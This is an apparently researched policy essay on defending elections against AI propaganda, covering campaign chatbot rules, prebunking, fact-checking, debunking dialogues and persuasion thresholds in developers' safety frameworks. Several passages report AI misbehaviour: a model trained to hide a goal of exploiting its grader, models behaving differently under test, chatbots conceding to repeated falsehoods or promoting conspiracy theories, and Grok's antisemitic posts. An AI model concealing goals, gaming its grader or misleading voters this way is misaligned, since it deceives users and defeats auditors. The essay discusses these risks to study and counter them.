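Most of these laws concern forged media or undisclosed bots. None would do much about an openly labelled campaign chatbot that is simply very persuasive. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, reports that such chatbots are spreading and warns that they may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

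In his project list for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggested several rules for content that political campaigns pay for and AI produces in real time, though he was unsure what a good law would look like. The law could require a campaign's chatbot to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same positions with every user. It could also restrict or ban payments to another organisation to change what its chatbot says. Finnveden accepts that such rules might make campaign chatbots dull, and thinks that would plausibly be good.

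The consistency rule is the most promising, because an auditor can test it. If a chatbot contradicts its official position in 1% of conversations, an auditor who runs 300 test conversations has a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction. Under the rule, the dam's supporters could no longer promise irrigation to farmers while promising anglers an untouched river. Honest campaigns would lose little, since tailoring messages to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive.

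AI can produce citations easily, but making them accurate is harder. A third of the chatbot responses in the Brennan Center's study contained broken links or misleading citations, so a strict rule on citation accuracy would have caught many honest mistakes. The rule might not make chatbots less persuasive either, since true claims are as persuasive as false ones.

The rule on payments would stop the dam's supporters from buying favourable answers from a popular chatbot. OpenAI already refuses political adverts, but a law would also bind its competitors. The law would not cover the more worrying cases, in which an owner slants a chatbot out of conviction or under pressure from a government that pays nothing.

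People who object on grounds of free speech point out that democratic politics consists of persuading voters. If a volunteer in a referendum may argue for a dam without citing sources, they say, a campaign should be allowed to do the same through a chatbot. Voters also have an interest in hearing the arguments, and a small party that can't afford canvassers may need a chatbot more than a rich party does. Enforcement might also fall to an agency under the government that wants the dam, and that agency could investigate the opposition's chatbot for bad citations in the last week of the campaign.

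That danger is greatest for rules that require officials to decide what is true or manipulative. It is much smaller when an outsider can check compliance without judging the argument, as with rules that the chatbot must disclose that it is a machine and who pays for it, and must tell everyone the same thing. Finnveden also suggested testing such rules in experiments before adopting them, to see whether they make it harder to instil false beliefs and how much they interfere with honest uses. A legislature could start those experiments at once and use the results to draft a law.

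## Helping people and institutions judge what they are told

Even strict limits on making and distributing propaganda would let much of it through, including the government's accurate but one-sided advert for the dam. Voters can judge such an advert properly only if they already know what it leaves out or can easily find out.

The measures in the table aim to help them do that. The lead times are rough estimates.

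| Measure | How long the effect lasts | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prebunking | About a month for texts and videos, less for games | Weeks |
| Media literacy courses | At least four months after a long school course | Months for one course, years to reach most voters |
| Context notes | As long as the note stays on the post | About three months for a large platform |
| Verified channels and call-back rules | As long as staff follow them | Days or weeks for a rule, months for the public to learn a channel |
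| AI fact-checking | Unclear, and people may not learn to judge claims themselves | None for existing chatbots, months for a tested public service |
| AI conversations about a false belief | At least two months in the main study | Weeks |
| AI advice with a public track record | Until the system changes | A year or more |

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking warns people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. *IPSR Model* (2025) compares it to vaccination, because people see a weakened example with the counter-argument, and because the protection is temporary. Before the dam referendum, a prebunking video might show an invented advert claiming that a town must build a bypass or face ruin, and then explain that the town has other options.

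In the best-known trial, in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques in YouTube advert slots. Within a day, they asked some viewers which technique a sample headline used. These viewers were about five percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people who had not seen a video. Each view cost around five cents, so each additional correct answer cost about a dollar.

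Showing people prebunking videos on YouTube is cheap, but someone who can name a manipulation technique in a quiz may still share a false story. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used the YouTube result in a simulation of Twitter. Even if every user saw the videos and the protection lasted the whole month, the average user would share only 1.6 fewer posts. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people. They found that prebunking texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effects of games faded faster. Reminders made the effects last longer. An election office should therefore run a prebunking campaign in the last few weeks before a vote rather than a year ahead.

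Prebunking can also make people distrust true information. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of prebunking games in 2023, they found that players had mostly become readier to call any headline false, whether or not it was. That would help a politician who wants to dismiss genuine footage. More encouragingly, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which written briefings on misinformation strategies improved American adults' judgement without making them more cynical. However, 15% of the people assigned to those briefings dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. The briefings also took longer to read, which may explain part of the effect.

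Prebunking also has to anticipate the techniques propagandists will use. The YouTube videos covered emotional language and false dichotomies, but the most persuasive chatbots in experiments mostly supplied many facts. A video about fearmongering would not prepare voters for a polite chatbot that cites forty statistics about hydroelectric power. It might be more useful to warn voters that a long list of facts can be one-sided, and to advise them to ask the chatbot for the best case against its position.

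### Teaching people to check

Media literacy courses teach people to judge sources and evidence, but short lessons have a mixed record. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a list of tips that Facebook had shown its users. The tips improved people's ability to distinguish mainstream from false news by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among educated Indians who used the internet, but had no measurable effect in a rural part of India. A 2021 study by Sumitra Badrinathan found that an hour of face-to-face training in the Indian state of Bihar also had no overall effect.

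A much longer course in the same state worked. Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues ran a trial with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages, in which some of the children took a four-month course on health misinformation. Those children became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement lasted at least four months after the course. By then it had also spread to political claims, which the course did not cover, and to the children's parents.

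This is the best evidence that people can learn a general skill and keep it. But a government would need years to train teachers and reach most of its schools, and many of the pupils would still be too young to vote. Such courses could be among the most valuable measures available if AI progress is slow, but few voters will have taken one if takeoff begins in 2028.

### Notes written by the crowd

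Context notes appear beneath a post and add facts or corrections. On X, where the system is called Community Notes, volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side win every dispute, so X looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Its algorithm explains each rating as

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ,

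where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the note's viewpoint matches the rater's. What remains, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal to people regardless of their viewpoint. X generally publishes a note only if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4. If only the dam's supporters like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to the shared viewpoint, and the note stays hidden.

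Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. Once a note appeared on a post, people reposted it an estimated 46% less than they would have without the note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was under 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. More than nine in ten proposed notes never appear.

AI could speed up Community Notes on X. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, though people still decide which ones to publish. An AI program can draft a note within minutes of a post, but if it drafts thousands, volunteers may not have time to rate them. Propagandists could also exploit the rating system by having AI-run personas spend months rating like supporters of opposite parties and then agree that a misleading note is helpful. Other platforms can adopt the system quickly because X has published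 its code. Meta announced its own version in January 2025 and began publishing notes in April.

### Verified channels and call-back rules

Some decisions are too important to depend on a person spotting a fake. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Later that year, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. He asked the caller which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

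A call-back rule makes checking a caller's identity routine. Suppose a clerk gets a call, apparently from the head of the election commission, telling her to close a polling station. Under the rule, she hangs up and calls the commission on a number from a list she already has, so she doesn't need to judge the voice. If 10% of clerks would believe a cloned voice and 95% follow the rule (both figures are invented), the proportion who act on a forged call falls from 10% to 0.5%, assuming that clerks who would believe the voice follow the rule as often as the others.

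There seems to be no published trial of call-back rules in election offices, but research on fraudulent emails suggests that training people to recognise fakes is a poor substitute. Grant Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system for eight months and found that trained employees fell for simulated attacks only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. A call-back rule costs almost nothing and can start within days, but offices need to practise it because staff are most likely to skip it when a caller sounds senior and urgent.

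The public needs a way to tell whether an official notice is genuine. An election office can announce well before a vote that every genuine notice will appear on one website, and ask local newspapers and radio stations to confirm by phone any notice that appears elsewhere. American offices can use an address ending in .gov, which only government bodies can obtain. A social media platform's verification badge is less reliable. In November 2022, after Twitter began selling blue ticks, someone bought one for an account that posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

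Verification shows who is speaking, but not whether they are telling the truth. The government that wants the dam has a verified account too.

### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

A chatbot can check a claim in seconds for anyone who asks. But a fact-checker that is usually right may leave people no better informed. In 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 people headlines, some with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not help people tell true from false overall. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. Current models make fewer mistakes, but people will probably still be misled by the ones that remain.

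Current models also differ in how well they resist pressure to agree with false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept insisting on falsehoods, such as that a square has five sides. The weakest of seven models agreed in 12.3% of its responses and the strongest in 0.08%. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same claim. A partisan could keep arguing until a weak model agreed, then post a screenshot of its answer.

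Users may not notice such failures. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for checking its answers made them more sceptical. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. How credible they found the exercise depended mainly on factors that predated it, including whether they already accepted the scientific consensus, so the people who most needed the correction were the least inclined to believe it.

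Relying on a chatbot may also stop people from learning to check claims themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people discussed news items with an AI over a month. They judged the items better while it was helping, but by the fourth week they were worse than at the start at judging new items alone. The sample is small, but the result suggests that AI fact-checking helps people while they use it without teaching them to do it themselves. People who depend on it would then be easier to mislead if someone tampered with the AI.

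### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most striking evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that facts couldn't change these beliefs because the beliefs satisfy emotional needs, such as a desire for certainty. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the facts presented to believers had been too general. A believer may know dozens of details about the collapse of the World Trade Center, and a standard leaflet addresses few of them.

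In one study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by answering that evidence in three rounds of conversation lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group discussed something else with the model. The conversations about the conspiracy theories reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect had not measurably faded two months later. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

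Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the study's published data contained stray rows from a coding error, and that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules for participants inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The reduction was still about 20% and still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The main finding therefore looks sound, although anyone who needs exact figures should use the corrected ones.

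Later experiments help explain this effect. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. It seems to depend on relevant evidence, which also made AI persuasive in political experiments. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) used similar conversations with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Their confidence in the claim fell, most of all among the firmest believers. Having the model also appeal to their values made no difference.

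A forgery released on the eve of a vote is harder to counter because nobody has gathered the evidence yet. The nearest test is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). Within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, the researchers had a model talk to people who suspected a plot. On a 100-point scale, belief fell about 7 points more than after an unrelated conversation, and 6 points more than after reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet. This did not increase their trust in the official account. Evidence of a benefit one to two months later was mixed.

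An election office could prepare such a chatbot in weeks, since it needs only a good model, careful instructions and verified facts. Getting people to use it would be harder. The participants were paid to talk, and someone who is sure the election office is corrupt may not be willing to use its chatbot.

### The same conversations can spread false beliefs

If chatbots can correct false beliefs by presenting evidence, they may also be able to create them by inventing evidence or choosing it selectively. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Afterward, the researchers corrected every false claim the model had made.

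| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against it (points) | Advantage for arguing against (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
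| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

OpenAI's standard safeguards for GPT-4o made almost no difference. One extra instruction, to argue only with accurate claims, cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the model about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, mostly did the same without the extra instruction, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to promote the theory.

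The instruction did not remove the danger, because the restricted model still raised belief by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, much as the advert for the dam did. A propagandist who controls a model can also delete the instruction. The instruction would help most when someone else tries to misuse an honest developer's product.

Three other results are reassuring. The corrections left people less convinced of the false theories than they had been before the experiment. Large changes of mind were also more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first of the four studies, 16% of people then moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. And people were cautious about spreading their new beliefs. The share who said they would publish a post supporting a theory rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it, which could have been chance,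 and fell by 24 points after a model argued against it. However, these were mock posts, and outside an experiment people would not be given a correction minutes after talking to the chatbot.

### Making AI better at arguing for the truth

"AI for epistemics" means using AI to improve how people and societies form their beliefs. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Finnveden, sets out which projects are worth doing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for this purpose before an intelligence explosion, so that they are already widely used when it begins.

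Finnveden wants projects to be durable, which rules out work that companies or better models will soon do anyway. AI researchers use the term "the bitter lesson" for the repeated finding that general methods with more computing power outperform specialized, hand-built ones. A project can also be worthwhile if it shows AI companies and governments how good AI advice could become, since these institutions will have the best models first and will make many of the most important decisions.

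By these standards, an experiment on which kinds of AI explanation lead people to the right answer would be a good project, because its results should still be useful when the models improve. A hand-written list of rules for spotting bad arguments about dams would be a poor one. Finnveden adds that experiments with people are more urgent than those with AI alone, because researchers can keep past events out of a new model's training data but can't make people forget them.

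One of the programme's aims is AI that is much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, which Finnveden calls asymmetric persuasion. The last column of the conspiracy table is a rough measure of this. A developer could publish such a figure for every new model, and if it fell, a regulator could ask why. The test would also have to cover ordinary political claims, because conspiracy theories are unusually easy to check.

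Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, has proposed a way to improve the figure. Researchers would train a model to mislead volunteers, study which techniques worked for false conclusions as well as true ones, and then train a second model to point out those techniques. The first model would be good at producing propaganda, so the researchers would have to keep it secure. Persuasion experiments done since the proposal have already covered part of this research, showing that people can't tell a false statistic from a true one in the middle of a conversation.

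### Earning trust with a track record

People can trust an adviser without understanding its reasoning if it has often been right before. Forecasting is a good way to build such a record because forecasts are public and numerical, can't be changed afterward, and can eventually be checked against what happened.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

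100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave it. A score of zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the averages.

| Period | Bots' average score |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
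| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was about a quarter of a percent, a statistical tie. The best individual people remain slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result on another test, ForecastBench, where AI had probably caught up with skilled humans by July. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people.

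An election commission could use this method now. It could ask several AI systems to forecast things that both campaigns care about and that will be settled soon, such as next quarter's electricity price, and publish the scores. After a year or so, voters would have some evidence about whether to trust what the best system says about the dam. That evidence would fall short of proof, because a system that forecasts quarterly prices well could still be wrong about the dam's effect on the valley, which may take thirty years to appear. Each record would also cover only one version of a system, so when a developer replaces its model, the commission would have to decide how much the old record still counts.

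### When the trusted assistant is the propagandist

If people rely on an assistant that corrects their mistakes and forecasts well, whoever controls it has a better propaganda channel than any newspaper or television station. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics.

The conspiracy experiments support this worry. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, towards the truth when the model was honest and away from it when it was not. Trust in AI also rose more after the model had argued for a conspiracy theory than against one, perhaps because people enjoy hearing that their suspicions were right. So users' satisfaction is not evidence that a model is honest. However, people who used AI often were harder to persuade than people who rarely did, so experience may offer some protection.

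People need a way to tell which AI assistants deserve trust. General distrust of AI would be a poor solution, because people would also lose the accurate corrections. None of the three main proposals for helping people tell the difference has had a full trial.

Of these measures, publishing rules for models is the furthest along. Finnveden wants developers to disclose how their models decide what to tell people. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. These documents give critics a standard to hold developers to, but they describe intended behavior, which may not match what the models do. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the chatbot made unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Publishing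 the instructions helped people find a likely cause within days, but it did not prevent the posts, and it would not have helped if the slant had come from training.

Outside auditors can test the model itself for political bias by asking it for the best case for a dam and the best case against it, then comparing the answers for length, quality and willingness to help. In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs of prompts on several models. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of them, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic was rating its own model alongside its rivals', but outsiders can repeat the test cheaply. To detect a difference of five percentage points in how often a model helps each side, an auditor needs about 1,600 answers per side, which a computer can collect in an afternoon.

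Finnveden also suggests subtler tests. An auditor could check whether a model gives evasive answers, or uses different sources, on questions that affect its developer's interests. Researchers could also test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with the model. If they do worse, the model may be misleading them through omissions, which ordinary fact-checking misses because each statement is true.

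Hidden loyalties are much harder to find. A model with a hidden loyalty favours some person or group and conceals it, perhaps until an occasion that matters. In the closest trial, published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Outside auditors today usually have no more access than the fourth team did. Laws or contracts could give them more. Forethought also recommends protecting whistleblowers, since an employee may know about a loyalty that no test would reveal.

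Governments could abuse audits, too. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A future government could use a similar rule to favour assistants that agree with it. Finnveden therefore suggests that institutions with different political leanings should each check the same system. If an auditor trusted by the dam's supporters and another trusted by its opponents both find a model fair, voters on each side have a reason to believe that finding.

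The third proposal is to keep several providers in competition, so that people can spot a slant in one assistant by comparing it with others. This already happens to some extent. GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories when three rivals did not, and anyone who asked all four would have noticed. But few people ask more than one assistant, and those who do may keep the one that agrees with them. The assistants also share errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text. If state media has filled the web with praise for the dam, all of them may repeat it. Adding weaker providers may not help. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than a team of the best ten.

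Competition is easiest to arrange for the few people who make the most important decisions. A government can require that a minister's AI adviser and the system that checks its advice come from different developers, and can give the opposition access to the same models. Both steps need only a change in purchasing rules, and nobody has to decide which assistant is neutral.

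## Setting the warning signs that trigger action

An election commission can't afford every defence at once, so it has to keep some in reserve. It should decide when to use them before a campaign begins, because after that each side will interpret new evidence to suit itself.

A warning threshold is an observable result or event, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. Before the dam referendum, the commission might announce that a polling firm will survey 1,000 voters every month, and that if more than 12% of them have asked the same chatbot about the dam, auditors will test that chatbot for political bias within two weeks. A threshold needs something to measure, someone to measure it, a level and an action.

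The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Thresholds ease the dilemma a little, because a government can decide how it will respond before the evidence arrives.

### How AI developers treat persuasion

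Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and many contain thresholds.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical. The company could not release a model rated high until safeguards had lowered the rating. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

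OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It added that many of the risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Persuasion meets the condition about measurement, since researchers routinely measure it, but the definition of severe harm excludes most propaganda. A government that won the dam referendum by deceit would have killed nobody, and no swing in votes, however large, would count as severe. That definition is defensible for a programme about weapons and cyberattacks, but it leaves someone else to set the thresholds for propaganda. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", a list for risks that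 don't yet meet the criteria.

European regulation brought the subject back in July 2025 with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. They are also expected to define measurable tiers of risk.

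OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is partly a public summary for this code. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples, but it defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for fake accounts, because testing a model cannot show how many accounts an operator will open. It is less convincing for persuasive conversation, which a developer can measure before release with a few hundred volunteers.

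Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company also sets a lower "alert threshold" so that its tests flag a model before it reaches the main threshold. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the main threshold and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards.

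Google's framework comes closest to a complete threshold for persuasion, but it has two weaknesses. It gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so an outsider can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also lets Google consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case releasing its own model adds little risk. That reasoning makes sense for one company, but if five developers have equally persuasive models, each can reason the same way, and all five models reach the public.

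In the 2024 version of its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. The company does test whether its models can run an influence campaign alone, but such a test becomes a warning threshold only if the company says beforehand which score would delay a release.

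### Testing a model for manipulation

Google has published the methods behind its manipulation tests. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For another, they told it only to pursue the goal and not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then rated their view again and could act on it, including with money.

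This is a demanding test because it measures how much more a conversation achieves than the one-sided leaflet given to the control group. The results are not comparable with AI's 13-point effect in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, where the control group chatted about an unrelated topic.

Gemini changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that differed between subjects and countries. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Gemini was least effective on health. An election commission therefore can't assume that a model that passed a test about food supplements in Britain is safe in a referendum about a dam in another country.

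The model used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told it to, but the number of tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds. This matters for thresholds because a computer can count tactics in thousands of transcripts overnight, while measuring beliefs requires human participants. A developer who relied on the count could release a model that rarely used these tactics but was very effective when it did.

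Google used these methods to assess Gemini 3 Pro under its framework and released the model in November 2025, which under the framework's rules means it judged the risk acceptable. That judgment required extrapolating a long way from the evidence. The threshold concerns harm on a severe scale, but researchers can't ethically do serious harm to volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues had to study mild outcomes, such as a poor choice in a simulated investment. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

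Google has released the materials, so others can run the same study. If people's ratings typically vary by about 25 points (an assumed figure), a commission that wanted to detect a 5-point effect would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5²,

or about 390 people in each group. A national election office could afford that for every major release.

### Five signs to watch

The table proposes five warning signs for propaganda. The levels are suggestions that a defender would need to adjust to the country and the vote.

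| Sign | Who could measure it | Suggested level | Passed by December 2026? | Suggested action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI persuades better than human experts | Government testing institutes | A clear lead over professional canvassers | Yes, in typed conversation | Make campaign chatbots disclose who pays for them and tell everyone the same thing |
| Persuasion by AI becomes cheap | Researchers with access to campaign accounts | Half the cost of traditional methods, including recruitment | Possibly | Make campaigns report what they spend on chatbots |
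| Influence operations run without human staff | AI developers and platforms | One confirmed campaign that ran for a month without human direction | No clear case | Lower posting limits and restrict new accounts |
| Many voters rely on one assistant | Polling firms | 12% of voters ask it about the vote | Unknown | Audit it for political bias |
| People dismiss genuine evidence as fake | Universities | A false denial works even against video | Not in the main study, which predates today's video tools | Have broadcasters and officials confirm the origin of important footage |

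Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI has already passed the first of these levels, and neither OpenAI nor Google had tied any action to that result. That level is now of little use as a warning, so defenders need one that AI hasn't yet reached. A good choice would be how long AI's effect on opinions lasts. About 15% of the effect remained ten months after a conversation. If more than half of a later model's effect lasted that long, a campaign could begin persuading people a year before a vote, and defences that start in the final weeks would be too late.

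Comparing only the cost of conversations is misleading, because most of a campaign's expense is finding people who are willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33, while an AI can hold the same conversation for a few pence. By that measure, AI became cheap long ago. The 2025 estimate that included the expense of finding people put chatbots, at the lower end, at just under half the cost of traditional methods, and models have since become more persuasive. A regulator would need campaigns' spending records to know whether they have passed the warning level.

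Propaganda operations without staff are harder to identify because investigators can rarely see who is behind an account. The best early evidence may come from developers' tests, such as Anthropic's simulated influence campaign, in which two models without safeguards completed more than half of the tasks. A commission could ask developers to report the share of tasks completed with every release, and prepare stricter posting limits when it reached, say, 80%.

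The 12% level for a single assistant comes from a calculation. Suppose the commission wants to be sure that no chatbot owner could change the margin of the referendum by more than one percentage point. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so

largest safe share = tolerable change in the margin / (2 × effect × share of the effect that lasts).

If a slanted conversation shifts agreement by 10 points, 40% of that shift lasts until the vote, and each remaining point moves 1% of the people reached, the answer is 1 / (2 × 10 × 0.4), or 12.5%. A survey of 1,000 people would measure such a share to within about two points. An estimated maximum of 13% of eligible British voters consulted chatbots before the 2024 election. That figure covers all chatbots together, so no single one can have been far above 12.5% then. Chatbot use has grown a great deal since, and pollsters rarely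 ask which assistant people consulted about a particular vote.

Politicians already dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. A useful warning sign would track whether people believe such claims, rather than how often politicians make them. In experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain support by falsely dismissing a written report of a scandal, but not when there was video of it. A university could repeat that experiment every year. If denials began to work against video too, election officials would know that showing people the footage was no longer enough to counter them.

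Each of these measurements will sometimes give a false alarm. If a commission checks five signs every month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about three false alarms a year. The first response should therefore be cheap, such as a second survey. Expensive or intrusive measures should wait until the second result agrees with the first.

### When the sign comes too late

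Some warning signs appear only after the harm has occurred. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, for example, covers AI that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That may be a fair basis for punishment, but a regulator who waits for proof of harm will often get it after the vote. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both a model's attempts to manipulate and the effects of those attempts.

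A sign can also be too late because the response takes time. If something doubles at a steady rate, a defender has to act at

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(lead time / doubling time).

Suppose the share of voters who ask one assistant about politics doubles every year. If the commission needs a year to set up its auditing team, it should start when the share reaches half the dangerous level, or about 6%. If the share doubles every four months, it should start at an eighth, or about 1.5%. But at that level a survey of 1,000 people would find only about 15 such voters, and chance alone could easily make this 8 or 22. When change is that fast, a threshold works for quick measures, such as a two-week audit by an existing team, but not for anything that takes a year to build, because the sign would become clear enough to trust only after it was too late to start.

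Under Google's framework, the company may test more often, or change its alert thresholds, if progress suggests that its safety margin is too small. But outsiders can't check whether the margin is large enough, because the framework doesn't give its size.

### When nobody is watching

In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The next day, three federal agencies announced that Russian operators had made the video. They could respond so quickly because they already employed people to track foreign influence.

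Much of that capacity has gone. Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists what happened at each body:

| Body | Its role | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Tracked foreign campaigns, and had uncovered an Iran-backed one aimed at Trump | The government scaled it back and moved many of its duties to other offices |
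| FBI task force on foreign influence | Investigated operations and shared findings with states and social media companies | Closed early in Trump's second term |
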